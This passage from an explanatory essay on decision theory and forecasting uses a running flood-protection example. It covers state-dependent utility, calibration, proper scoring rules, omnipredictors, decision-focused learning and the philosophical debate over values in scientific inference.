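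The alternative beliefs can be strange. In Demski's example, a traveller has to go left or right. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a village worth 0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. The two worlds are equally likely, and the traveller hasn't decided where to go. Rotating the picture by 30 degrees gives a traveller who also prefers to go left, but believes that going left makes Left World only about 25% likely and going right makes it about 69% likely. Larger differences between the payoffs in Left World make up for this.

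An observer could reject these beliefs by assuming the traveller knows that choosing a path doesn't affect where the city is. In this example, only the original probabilities satisfy that assumption. The assumption is very reasonable, but the observer can't infer it from the ranking.

The obvious reply to Demski is that planners show their beliefs in ways other than through their choices. If the town's hydrologist counted 20 floods in 200 seasons of gauge records, wrote down "10%" and says so when asked, then 10% is a much better account of what the town believes than 5.5%. The economist Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quoted, held that true probabilities make sense only if theorists take them as a starting point and rely on what people say. But people may lie or misjudge their own beliefs. Paying them for accuracy may not help, because a payment can also be worth more in a flood. A hydrologist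 whose own house would need repairs after a flood would do best under an ordinary Brier score by reporting 18%.

Non-uniqueness therefore means that a ranking reveals little about a planner, but the planner may still have beliefs separate from its values. A town that records probabilities and losses separately has a definite belief about floods, while a planner that stores only a combined value for each action, like the cook who thought of roast lamb, may have no separate beliefs.

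### Recovering a belief despite state-dependent utility

An observer can find the town's belief by asking about imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities. Suppose there are two lotteries, each with an even chance of a flood. One pays 2 if the river floods, and the other pays 4 if it doesn't. If the town is indifferent between them, money must be worth twice as much to it in a flood. The town's real ticket price of 2/11 is equivalent to odds of 2 to 9. Halving these odds to correct for the extra value of money in a flood gives 1 to 9, or a 10% chance of a flood.

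The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proved a theorem based on this idea, but it requires more than lotteries with matching odds. The man whose wife is ill would have to compare, for example, "$100 and she has certainly lived" with "$0 and she has certainly died". Baccelli called these impossible choices, because nobody could have both options at once. He still argued that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond actual choices, at least when the planner can't influence the event.

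Karni and Schmeidler, in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, relied on how a planner's preferences change with new information about which state is likely. If a trusted engineer announced that the chance of a flood had risen to 50%, the town would pay up to 2/3 for the ticket. This again shows that money is worth twice as much to the town in a flood as it is otherwise. The purchase would be real, but the observer has to assume that the town believes the engineer.

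The economist Jacques Drèze studied planners who can influence the event. Their influence normally makes bets harder to interpret, as with the council that could bet on its own dredging, but a planner's efforts to change the odds may also reveal what it wants. Drèze and Rustichini surveyed this approach alongside hypothetical preferences. The approach can't help with the man in the hospital, who has no influence over the operation, and *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) argues that influence isn't enough in general. Baccelli's other 2019 paper argues that influence isn't always necessary either, because planners who depart from expected utility in certain ways can reveal their beliefs without it.

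Tsakas proposed a method that uses ordinary bets on something the planner has no stake in, which he called a *proxy*. Suppose a stranger has predicted a flood, and the town learns that there is an even chance that he is a charlatan whose prediction is pure noise. The town privately believes that the chance of a flood is 10%, and would raise this to 30% if it knew he was an expert. An observer can find the 10% as follows:

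1. Offer a ticket that pays 1 if the stranger is a charlatan, and refund the price if the river doesn't flood. The town will pay up to 0.25. Money is worth twice as much in a flood, but the town can win or lose on this ticket only in a flood, so the doubling cancels out.
2. Offer the same ticket, but refund the price if the river floods. The town will pay up to 0.5625.
3. Find the chance of a flood, *m*, that makes these prices fit the even chance that he is a charlatan: 0.25*m* + 0.5625(1 − *m*) = 0.5. This gives *m* = 0.2, the town's belief after hearing the prediction.
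4. Calculate the chance of a flood if he is a charlatan: 0.25 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.1. A charlatan's prediction tells the town nothing, so this is what it believed originally.

The method replaces the assumption that money has a constant value with a much weaker one, that the town doesn't care whether the stranger is a charlatan once it knows whether the river has flooded. The observer can choose a proxy that makes this plausible. Another of Tsakas's examples is a clinical trial in which a patient may have received either a drug or a placebo, but the method works there only if the drug has no side effects that the patient's wife would care about.

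The observer also needs a proxy that would change the town's mind substantially. In the example, if the second price came out one percentage point too high, the calculation would give 11.2% instead of 10%. If learning that the stranger was an expert would raise the town's estimate only from 10% to 12%, the same error would give 23%. If the town would ignore even an expert, both prices would be 0.5 and the observer would learn nothing from them. Tsakas assumed that people update their beliefs correctly, although he thought that extra data could correct for predictable mistakes.

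### Forecasts hidden inside utilities

Even a planner that records its probabilities and utilities separately will usually build some forecasts into its utilities. Savage recognised that what people treat as the final result of a decision is usually itself uncertain, because more will follow from it, and the statistician Glenn Shafer pressed the same point. Unless an outcome's description includes everything that follows, its value depends partly on what the planner expects to happen next.

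For example, suppose repairs account for 30 of the town's loss of 50 from an unprotected flood. The other 20 comes from a 40% chance that the town's largest employer would move away after a flood, which would cost the town another 50. If the council learns that this chance is 80%, the loss rises to 30 + 0.8 × 50 = 70. The town wants the same things as before, but it should now pay 4 for protection whenever the chance of a flood is above 5.7%, instead of 8%. If it starts buying protection when the chance is 7%, an observer may think it has become more afraid of floods or expects more of them, when it has only changed its forecast about the employer.

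Jeffrey's theory makes these forecasts explicit, because it defines the desirability of a flood as an average over everything that might follow. Shafer's "constructive" decision theory, which Denœux (2019) describes in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, replaces utilities with goals. A council that made keeping the employer one of its goals would have to ask directly how likely a flood is to drive the employer away. But the goal itself depends partly on another forecast, because one reason the council wants to keep the employer is the wages it expects the firm to pay.

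## Giving one forecast to people with different goals

It is difficult to infer the town's beliefs from its choices, but a forecaster can publish a probability directly and leave the values to other people. If the hydrologist forecasts a 10% chance, the town (which acts above 8%) and the farm (which acts above 80%) can both decide correctly, even though the hydrologist doesn't know what either stands to lose.

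She couldn't serve both if she announced only whether to expect a flood. At 10% she would presumably announce "no flood expected", so the town would go unprotected and its expected loss would be 5 instead of 4. A warning whenever the chance exceeded 8% would suit the town, but a farm that obeyed it would spend 4 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. Every yes-or-no announcement depends on a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the user's costs and losses. The strongest argument for separating forecasts from values is that a probability lets each user apply their own threshold.

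### What a calibrated forecast guarantees

Users also need to trust the stated probability without adjusting it. Suppose the hydrologist forecasts 2% in half of all seasons and 18% in the other half, and her forecasts are calibrated, so the river floods at those rates. The town protects itself only in the 18% seasons, at a cost of 4. In the 2% seasons its expected loss is 0.02 × 50 = 1, so its average expected loss across all seasons, including the cost of protection, is 2.5.

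*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that calibration gives every user, whatever their loss function. The first, *no surprises*, means that over many seasons the town will lose 2.5 on average, as it expected. The second, *no regrets*, means that the town couldn't have done better with any other rule for responding to the forecasts. It would have lost 4 instead of 1 by protecting itself in a 2% season, and 9 instead of 4 by leaving itself unprotected in an 18% season.

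Calibration doesn't make a forecast informative, though. A hydrologist who announced 10% every season would also be calibrated, but the town would then buy protection every season and lose 4 instead of 2.5.

Some users can also do well with badly calibrated forecasts. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the rest. It rains on 20% of the first group of days and 80% of the second, so the forecasts are wrong by 20 percentage points every day. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is at least 50% loses nothing, because the corrected forecasts would lead to the same choices. But someone with a threshold of 30% would carry an umbrella on all the 40% days, when the corrected forecast of 20% would have told them to leave it at home.

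Hu and Wu proposed measuring miscalibration by the largest loss it could cause any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a forecaster makes *T* successive predictions while an adversary who knows her strategy picks the outcomes. By choosing her forecasts partly at random, she can make this worst-case loss shrink almost as fast as 1/√*T*. No method can make the average gap between forecasts and frequencies shrink that quickly, so it is easier to limit users' losses than to make forecasts calibrated in the usual sense.

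Checking that she has succeeded is harder. Gopalan and colleagues showed that nobody can estimate the worst-case loss from a limited record of past forecasts if users might correct the forecasts in any way. An estimate is possible if the corrections never reverse the order of the forecasts, as when users read 40% as 20% and 60% as 80%.

### Where to spend limited accuracy

Now suppose the hydrologist can publish only 5% or 50%, perhaps because the town's warning sign has two settings. She believes the chance is 10%, so she rounds it to 5%. The town then doesn't protect itself, and its expected loss rises from 4 to 5, while the farm's decision stays the same. Rounding up to 50% would have been a much larger error, but both the town and the farm would have made the right decision.

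With two settings, she can give the town everything it needs by changing the sign at 8%, or do the same for the farm by changing it at 80%, but not both. Three settings would be enough for both: below 8%, between 8% and 80%, and above 80%. Each additional user with a different threshold requires one more setting. If she has no idea who will read the sign, she needs a fine scale from 0 to 100%.

Even a calibrated forecaster can face this problem. Suppose she can't distinguish seasons with a 2% chance of a flood from equally common seasons with a 12% chance. If she forecasts 7% for all of them, she is calibrated, but the town never protects itself and loses 3.5 per season on average. If better instruments let her tell the seasons apart, the town would protect itself in the 12% seasons and lose only 2.5 on average, a saving of 1 per season, while the farm would save nothing. If she instead confused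 70% with 90%, better instruments would save the farm 0.25 per season and wouldn't help the town.

So a forecaster with a limited budget has to choose whose decisions to improve. This choice doesn't have to bias any of her forecasts, but to make it well she needs some idea of who will use them.

### A proper score is a weighting of decisions

People who grade forecasts have to make a similar choice. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that a proper scoring rule, under which honest forecasts get the best expected score, amounts to a weighting over two-action decisions with different thresholds. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, built up to this result from a decision about carrying an umbrella, and the same steps work for the town and the farm.

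The first step is to count only the losses that a better decision would have avoided. If the river floods and the town is unprotected, it loses 50 when it could have lost 4, so the avoidable loss is 46. If the town buys protection and there is no flood, the avoidable loss is 4. For the farm, the corresponding figures are 1 and 4. Adding the two users together gives a penalty for each forecast:

| Forecast | Penalty if the river floods | Penalty if it does not |
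|---|---|---|
| Up to 8% | 46 + 1 = 47 | 0 |
| Above 8%, up to 80% | 1 | 4 |
| Above 80% | 0 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

A hydrologist who believes the chance is 10% expects a penalty of 4.7 from a forecast in the top row, 3.7 from one in the middle row and 7.2 from one in the bottom row. She can do no better than report 10%, so the rule is proper. But she would do equally well by reporting 70%, because the town and the farm would each act as they would on a forecast of 10%.

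The next step is to include other thresholds. For a decision with threshold *q* and stakes *W*, failing to prepare for the event costs *W*(1 − *q*) and preparing unnecessarily costs *Wq*. The town has *q* = 0.08 and *W* = 50, which gives 46 and 4. Let *m*(*q*) be the weight on decisions with threshold *q*, which combines how common they are with how much is at stake in them. The penalties for a forecast *x* are then:

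**If the event happens: ∫<sub>*x*</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − *q*) *m*(*q*) d*q***

**If it does not: ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> *q* *m*(*q*) d*q***

Apart from a few odd cases, every proper scoring rule has this form. If almost every threshold has some weight, the rule is strictly proper, because any misreport could lead somebody to the wrong decision.

Setting *m*(*q*) to 2 everywhere gives (1 − *x*)² and *x*², which is the Brier score. The Brier score therefore gives all thresholds equal weight. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by −ln *x* if the event happens, has weights of 1/[*q*(1 − *q*)]. It gives the town's threshold of 8% about 3.4 times as much weight as a threshold of 50%. Levinstein thought something like it would suit forecasts of house fires, because a homeowner would pay far more for insurance at a 1% risk than at 0.01%. For rain, he preferred a rule that gives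 more weight to thresholds near 50%, because he thought most decisions about umbrellas and picnics have thresholds in that range.

Two proper scoring rules can therefore rank the same forecasters differently. If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who announces 5% does better under the Brier score than one who announces 20%, since 5% is closer. Under the rule in the table, the one who announces 20% does better, because the town would then protect itself. People can rank two forecasters without choosing between scoring rules only when one does at least as well as the other at every threshold.

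A council can use this result to build its values into a score without distorting the forecasts. When it multiplied the penalty only in flood seasons, the hydrologist had a reason to exaggerate the risk. If it instead puts extra weight on thresholds near 8%, she has a reason to be more precise where the town needs it, and she still does best by reporting the probability she believes.

Levinstein concluded that the value of an accurate belief is "quasi-separable" from its practical value. Accuracy is valuable because it helps people make decisions, but they can assess that value before they know which decision they will face. He assumed that neither the belief nor the decision affects the event, so his argument doesn't cover the levee that residents will finish only if they expect to finish it.

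### One predictor for many loss functions

A computer model may have to forecast floods for thousands of houses from facts such as their height and distance from the river. It will rarely learn the true probability for each house, so its makers need to know whether an imperfect model can still be useful to people with different losses. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) studies this question. It gives the example of predicting whether someone has an infectious disease. That prediction might help them decide whether to go for a walk or whether to work in a nursing home, where a mistake would be far more serious. New treatments might also bring risks that nobody knew about when they trained the model.

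An *omnipredictor* is a single model that people can use with any loss function in some family. Let *x* be the facts about a house, let *y* be 1 if it floods and 0 if it doesn't, and let *f*(*x*) be the forecast. The definition also needs a set *C* of comparison rules, each of which goes straight from the facts to an action *c*(*x*). The model *f* is an omnipredictor if, for every loss function ℓ in the family, there is a function *k*<sub>ℓ</sub> that turns forecasts into actions so that:

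**average of ℓ(*y*, *k*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*f*(*x*))) ≤ lowest average of ℓ(*y*, *c*(*x*)) for any *c* in *C*, plus ε**

People would use it as follows:

1. An engineer trains *f* once, without knowing the loss function.
2. A user chooses a loss function ℓ.
3. For each house, the user treats *f*(*x*) as the true probability and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. This is essentially what *k*<sub>ℓ</sub> does. A user with the town's losses would protect any house with a forecast above 8%.

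The last step requires no more data, but the user does almost as well as someone who knew the loss function from the start and picked the best rule in *C* for it.

Ordinary calibration isn't enough for this. Suppose half the houses are by the river, with an 18% chance of flooding, and half are uphill, with a 2% chance. A model that forecasts 10% for every house is calibrated. With that forecast, householders with the town's costs and losses would all buy protection, at 4 each. The simple rule of protecting only the houses by the river would have cost them an average of 2.5, including flood losses.

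Gopalan and colleagues therefore required *multicalibration*, which in their version means that no rule in *C* can pick out likelier floods among houses with the same forecast. More precisely, within each such group of houses:

**|average of *c*(*x*)*y* − (average of *c*(*x*)) × (average of *y*)| ≤ α**

Here α is a small number. To test the model that forecasts 10% everywhere, let *c*(*x*) be 1 for a house by the river and 0 for a house uphill. The expression is then 0.09 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the model fails the test for any α below 0.04. A training program can search for a rule like *c* and use it to split the houses into two groups, with forecasts of 18% and 2%. It then searches again within each group and stops when it can't find another useful rule.

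To see why multicalibration works, take all the houses with the same forecast *p*, and any competing rule from *C*:

1. The rule may choose different actions for different houses. Replace them with just two: the rule's average action for houses that will flood, and its average action for houses that won't. This can't increase the loss if the loss function is *convex*, which means that an average action is never worse than the average of the separate losses. Nobody could do this in practice, because they would have to know which houses will flood, but it only makes the competitor stronger.
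2. Multicalibration implies that the two average actions are almost the same. Replacing both with a single action therefore makes little difference, as long as the loss doesn't change abruptly.
3. The best single action for houses that flood with probability *p* is *k*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*p*), which is what the user already does.

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) offered a more direct explanation. In a simulated world where each house floods with exactly the probability that the model forecasts, trusting the forecasts would be the best policy. If moving from the simulation to the real world changes the user's average loss by at most ε, both under this policy and under every competing rule, then the average loss from trusting the forecasts in the real world is at most 2ε higher than that of the best competing rule.

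For several families of loss functions, this argument only needs forecasts that are calibrated overall and *multiaccurate*, which is a weaker requirement than full multicalibration. Multiaccurate roughly means that the average forecast matches the average outcome within each of many groups.

### What an omnipredictor does not promise

An omnipredictor only has to do about as well as the rules in *C*, which might be poor. If none of them includes the old dam, the model can leave it out too, and every user downstream will be unprepared if the dam fails. The loss also has to be a sum over separate cases, which rules out problems like a council deciding which house should get its only pump. Gopalan and colleagues showed that multicalibration may not be enough when the loss isn't convex.

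An omnipredictor can even get the average wrong. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, and their argument also works for houses. Suppose half the houses will flood, but in a pattern too complicated for any rule in *C* to detect. A model that forecasts 50% for every house is then an omnipredictor, because no rule in *C* can do noticeably better. If we raise the forecast to 100% for every house that will flood and leave the others at 50%, users can only benefit, because every change is towards the truth. The model is therefore still an omnipredictor, but its average forecast is now 75%, while only 50% of the houses will flood.

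A council that used this model to plan emergency beds would prepare 50% more than it needed. Householders would still do at least as well as with any rule in *C*, but their losses might differ from what they expected. Casacuberta and colleagues also studied a stronger guarantee, which requires a user's advantage over each competing rule to be about the same in the simulated world as in the real one. They proved that this guarantee does require a form of calibration and multiaccuracy.

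Forecasting an amount is harder than forecasting a yes-or-no event, because a single number may not be enough. *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) describes a shop that sells an item for $1 and buys it at a wholesale price that changes daily. If unsold items are worthless, the shop should add stock until the chance of selling one more item equals the wholesale price in dollars. At a wholesale price of $0.20, it should stock the amount that demand exceeds on 20% of days, and at $0.80, the amount exceeded on 80% of days. The owner can't work out either amount from a forecast of average demand alone.

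The forecaster therefore has to decide which facts about demand to report. If users could have any loss function that doesn't change abruptly, the number of facts needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error they can tolerate. If the loss functions are also convex, it grows roughly as 1/ε<sup>2/3</sup>. For an error of 0.001, that means about 1,000 facts in the first case and about 100 in the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. So the forecaster needs to know roughly what kind of loss functions users might have, but not which one each user has.

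### The cost of serving everyone

Early methods for training omnipredictors needed vastly more data than training a model for one loss function, so they were of little practical use. The table shows how the amount of data needed grows as the permitted error ε shrinks, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Goal | Data needed grows as | Halving the error multiplies the data by |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best rule for one loss function | 1/ε<sup>2</sup> | 4 |
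| Omnipredictor, by a 2023 method | 1/ε<sup>10</sup> | 1,024 |
| Omnipredictor, by a 2025 method | 1/ε<sup>2</sup> | 4 |
| Calibration with multiaccuracy | at least 1/ε<sup>2.5</sup> | at least 5.7 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε<sup>3</sup> | 8 |

The 2025 method comes from *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim), which concludes that for a very broad family of loss functions there is "essentially no cost to omniprediction compared to loss minimization". The method relies on the same connection with thresholds that Schervish used. A user who treats forecasts as true probabilities is in effect grading them with a proper scoring rule, which is a weighting of thresholds. The method therefore has to remove only the errors that appear when someone divides the forecasts at a threshold, and can leave other kinds of miscalibration alone.

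Their model chooses partly at random, so it may give different forecasts for the same house. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reports that Gibbs and Tibshirani have since achieved the same rate with fixed forecasts, for losses that are proper scoring rules. The amount of data needed also depends on how complicated the comparison rules and loss functions are, so "no cost" doesn't mean that a small amount of data will be enough.

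Forecasts that offer users more than an omnipredictor does may be harder to produce. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) proves that the minimum of 1/ε<sup>2.5</sup> for calibration with multiaccuracy applies even to models that choose at random. But Casacuberta and colleagues pointed out that the added difficulty depends on measuring calibration by the average gap between forecasts and frequencies. Okoroafor and colleagues' weaker form of calibration avoids this difficulty and still protects users from surprises about their own losses.

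### Training a forecast for a single decision

Some researchers take the opposite approach and train a model to produce good decisions for one user. This is called *decision-focused learning*, and like value equivalence in world models, it allows errors that don't affect the goal. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compared it with the traditional method. In both methods, an analyst starts with a family of possible models:

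- To *estimate first*, the analyst finds the model that best fits the data, usually by maximum likelihood, and then chooses the best action according to that model.
- To *integrate* the two steps, the analyst finds the model whose recommended action would have cost the user least on past data.

Suppose the town has to stock sandbags every year. Each unused bag costs 1 and each missing bag costs 9, so the town should order enough to leave a 10% chance of running out. The council assumes that the number of bags it will need follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40, so it has to estimate only the average. It should then order about 51 bags more than the average.

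If the assumption is true, the council should estimate first, calculating the average of past years and then adding 51. The integrated method would adjust the average until the resulting order would have cost the least in the past, which depends heavily on a few of the worst years. With plenty of data, the variance of its order from one set of records to another would be about 2.9 times as large, and so would the average cost of its errors.

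Suppose the town really needs 80 bags in four years out of five and 180 in the fifth. The average is still 100 and the standard deviation is still 40, but the curve is the wrong shape. A council that estimated first would order 151 bags however many years of data it had, at an average cost of about 109. The integrated method would lead it to order 180, at an average cost of 80, but the analyst would have to set the model's average to about 129 when the true average is 100.

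Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that this reversal holds for a broad class of smooth problems with enough data. If the family of models contains the true one, estimating first is better on average, because maximum likelihood then makes the most accurate use of the data. It is also no more likely than the integrated method to exceed any given level of avoidable loss. The integrated method is better when the family doesn't contain the true model. Their experiments with stocking and investment problems supported these results and showed similar trends with less data.

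The integrated method can also be harder to carry out. A small change in a forecast usually leaves the decision unchanged, but sometimes it reverses the decision. A training program that adjusts the model in small steps may therefore have no indication of which direction to adjust it. Elmachtoub and colleagues explain that earlier researchers dealt with this by training on a smoother substitute for the true cost.

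An analyst choosing between the methods rarely knows whether the family of models includes the true one. The choice also depends on how many people use the model. Suppose a haulier uses the council's model too, to decide how many sandbags her trucks should be able to carry. She loses 1 for each bag of capacity above or below what she needs.

| Model | Town's average cost | Haulier's average cost |
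|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, estimated first | 109 | 32 |
| Bell curve, fitted to the town's decision | 80 | 49 |
| 80 bags in four years out of five, 180 in the fifth | 80 | 20 |

Fitting the bell curve to the town's decision saves the town 29 and costs the haulier 17. As with the hydrologist's restricted model of the seasons, a more flexible model would remove the conflict. The true distribution is at least as good for both users as any bell curve, and the council could have found it in its own records. Omnipredictors take this approach, since they can be more complicated than any of the rules they compete with. If the council has to keep the bell curve, it must choose between the town and the haulier.

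## Dividing the work between forecasters and decision-makers

When a council has to keep an inaccurate model, whoever fits the model decides whether the town or the haulier benefits. Governments often try to keep such choices away from their experts by asking them how likely each outcome is and leaving elected or appointed officials to judge how good or bad it would be. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether experts can estimate these probabilities without making value judgements.

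### Accepting a hypothesis or stating its probability

The best-known argument that they can't comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He didn't rely on the fact that scientists choose their problems and have personal biases, because a critic could reply that neither is part of scientific method. He argued instead:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
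2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

For example, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Let *A* be the cost of accepting a false hypothesis, *R* the cost of rejecting a true one, and *p* the probability that the hypothesis is true. Accepting it has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*, which gives:

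**Accept if *p* > *A*/(*A* + *R*)**

If wrongly calling the drug safe is 999 times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, the scientist needs a probability above 99.9% that it is safe. If passing faulty buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, a probability above 80% that they are good is enough. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

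The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such errors *inductive risk*. According to *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000), Hempel thought values could help set the standard for accepting a hypothesis but could never be evidence for it.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, and concluded that scientists shouldn't do it. He imagined a test showing that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of active virus. The vaccine could be used for children or for pet monkeys. Suppose a doctor needs a probability of 99.9% to use it, a vet needs 90%, and the actual probability is 97%. The vet should use the vaccine and the doctor shouldn't, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is virus-free will mislead one of them. Always applying the strictest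 standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey therefore thought that scientists should report the probability and let each user decide, just as one flood forecast can serve both the town and the farm.

He acknowledged that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and that it doesn't resemble ordinary science. Textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them.

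Rudner had anticipated the proposal three years earlier. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is *p* has still accepted a hypothesis, this time about the probability. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept this kind of hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view.

In the river example, if a hydrologist counts 20 floods in 200 seasons, her estimate is 10%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be below the town's threshold of 8%. She doesn't have to accept that the chance is exactly 10% to report 10%. If she thought it equally likely to be 7% or 13%, the town's expected loss without protection would still be 5, because the average is still 10%. Her doubts matter when someone has to decide whether to pay for more records, and that decision does depend on what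 the town could lose. Rudner's rejoinder therefore shows that values help determine when to stop investigating, but not that she should give a higher figure to a town with more to lose.

### Decisions that scientists make during a study

Douglas argued that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a conclusion to report. Her examples come from research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals.

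Researchers first have to choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals they will count as an effect. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to unnecessary regulation, which costs industry money, while missed effects harm public health. A larger study could reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

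The researchers then have to classify what they see. In an influential 1978 study, toxicologists at Dow Chemical looked for tumours in the livers of female rats, some of which had received dioxin. Pathologists later re-examined the slides twice, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and once for the paper industry, and got different counts. The seven pathologists who did the last review, in 1990, disagreed so often that they voted, and treated four votes out of seven as a consensus. Their review led Maine to relax its regulations. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved the problem, because the higher doses caused other visible liver damage, and most of the borderline cases were on slides from the rats with that damage.

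Finally, someone has to interpret the results. Some toxicologists assume that every poison has a threshold below which it is harmless. Others assume that carcinogens have no threshold, as with radiation, where a single damaged cell can become a tumour. The rats given the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, but there were only 50 of them. If that dose caused cancer in one extra rat in a hundred, there would be a 60% chance (0.99<sup>50</sup>) of seeing no extra cases. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't, such as the United States.

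Douglas concluded that scientists should consider the foreseeable harm from an error when making each of these choices. Scientists can't leave this to officials, who rarely learn that there was a choice. She didn't want scientists to see whatever they hoped to see, and she thought values had little role where the chance of error was negligible.

This argument is harder to answer than Rudner's, because scientists can't attach a probability to every small decision. But making every doubtful choice in the cautious direction biases the total. Suppose there are ten borderline slides, each with an even chance of showing a malignant tumour. A cautious pathologist would report ten tumours, one worried about excessive regulation would report none, and the best estimate is five. If officials then add a safety margin to the cautious figure, they count the danger to the public twice, as the town did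 when its hydrologist exaggerated the chance of a flood. The pathologists could instead report how many slides were borderline. Douglas's argument is most convincing when scientists have no practical way to report the doubt.

### Making claims weaker until they are safe

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can nearly always report their uncertainty. They can give a range instead of a single number, run several models, or repeat the analysis with different significance levels. They can also say that an outcome is possible, or that a result follows from a particular assumption. Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities, but Betz allowed them to say less when they don't know enough to give a probability.

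Douglas had already objected in a 2009 book that scientists would still have to judge whether their statement of uncertainty was accurate enough. Betz replied that they can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the claim that coal burns or that Africa is larger than Australia. They could still be wrong, but decision-makers don't need to worry about doubts of that kind.

He cited the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which describes six levels of knowledge. At the lowest, scientists barely understand the process. Next they can say whether a quantity will rise or fall, then give its rough size, then a range, then a probability, and finally a full probability distribution. Authors who can't justify a statement at one level are supposed to move down to a weaker one.

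Weakening a claim also makes it less useful. From the gauge records, the hydrologist could put the chance at roughly 6 to 14%, or more safely at 3 to 17%. A range of 0 to 100% would be safest, but it would help nobody. If she publishes only one range, she has to weigh the risk of being wrong against the risk of being useless. She can mostly avoid this choice by publishing several ranges or the whole distribution.

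But institutions often require experts to use a simpler scale. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argued that translating beliefs into such a scale reintroduces value judgments. For example, the IPCC uses "very unlikely" for probabilities up to 10% and "unlikely" for probabilities up to 33%. If a hydrologist thinks the chance of a flood is between 6% and 14%, her estimate doesn't fit neatly into either category. Choosing "very unlikely" may falsely reassure people, while choosing "unlikely" leaves out much of what she knows and may lead some readers to spend money on protection they don't need.

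Steele also defended Rudner's rejoinder by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. The hydrologist chooses what to publish, even if she can't choose what she believes. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a direct reply to Betz, argues that the IPCC's authors must translate too.

Betz's proposal therefore answers Rudner's original argument. It also answers Douglas's argument where scientists can publish the alternatives, but not Steele's when readers or institutions insist on a short scale. Betz acknowledged that scientists may lack the time or money to find every uncertainty and test every alternative, but he thought they should still get as close to this ideal as they can.

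### Whether experts can hand over their values

Winsberg (2024) argued in *Managing Values in Science* that when experts can't avoid using values, it isn't practical for them to use the public's values or to disclose their own. He took values to be the utilities of decision theory, which specify how much of one thing a person would give up for another. A scientist who is told that a citizen values the environment would still need to know how much the citizen would sacrifice for it.

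Winsberg imagined asking a friend who is an expert on trucks whether you can cross the road before one hits you. To answer yes or no, your friend has to estimate the risk and decide how much risk is worth taking. Telling your friend to "err on the side of safety" doesn't help much unless you also say how far to err.

Winsberg's more realistic case is a 2021 model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa. The modellers estimated that a minimum of 10 rand per standard drink would reduce drinking by 4.4%, raise spending on alcohol by 18%, and prevent 20,585 deaths over twenty years. They divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. With ten groups, readers could have seen whether the policy shifted money from the poorest tenth to the next poorest. Someone who cares a great deal about the poorest tenth would want that detail, while someone who cares mainly about saving lives might consider it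 a distraction. The choice could also depend on how much the modellers cared about poverty thirty years from now compared with poverty today. He concluded that nobody could write down all the values such a model requires and give them to the modellers.

Some of this is less damaging than it sounds, because your friend could tell you that the truck has a 1% chance of hitting you and let you decide. Winsberg replied that people can't reliably separate their probabilities from their values, even in their own minds, which he considered nearly self-evident. The experiments on wishful thinking suggest that the difficulty varies, because people separated the two in card games but not with ambiguous patterns.

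Winsberg also counted every choice as value-laden, including following a convention such as the 5% significance level, because a scientist could always depart from the convention. He defined values as whatever we have to attribute to people to make sense of their decisions as rational, whether or not they are aware of those values. This definition makes it easy to find values in every decision, but it doesn't show that they raised or lowered any particular estimate.

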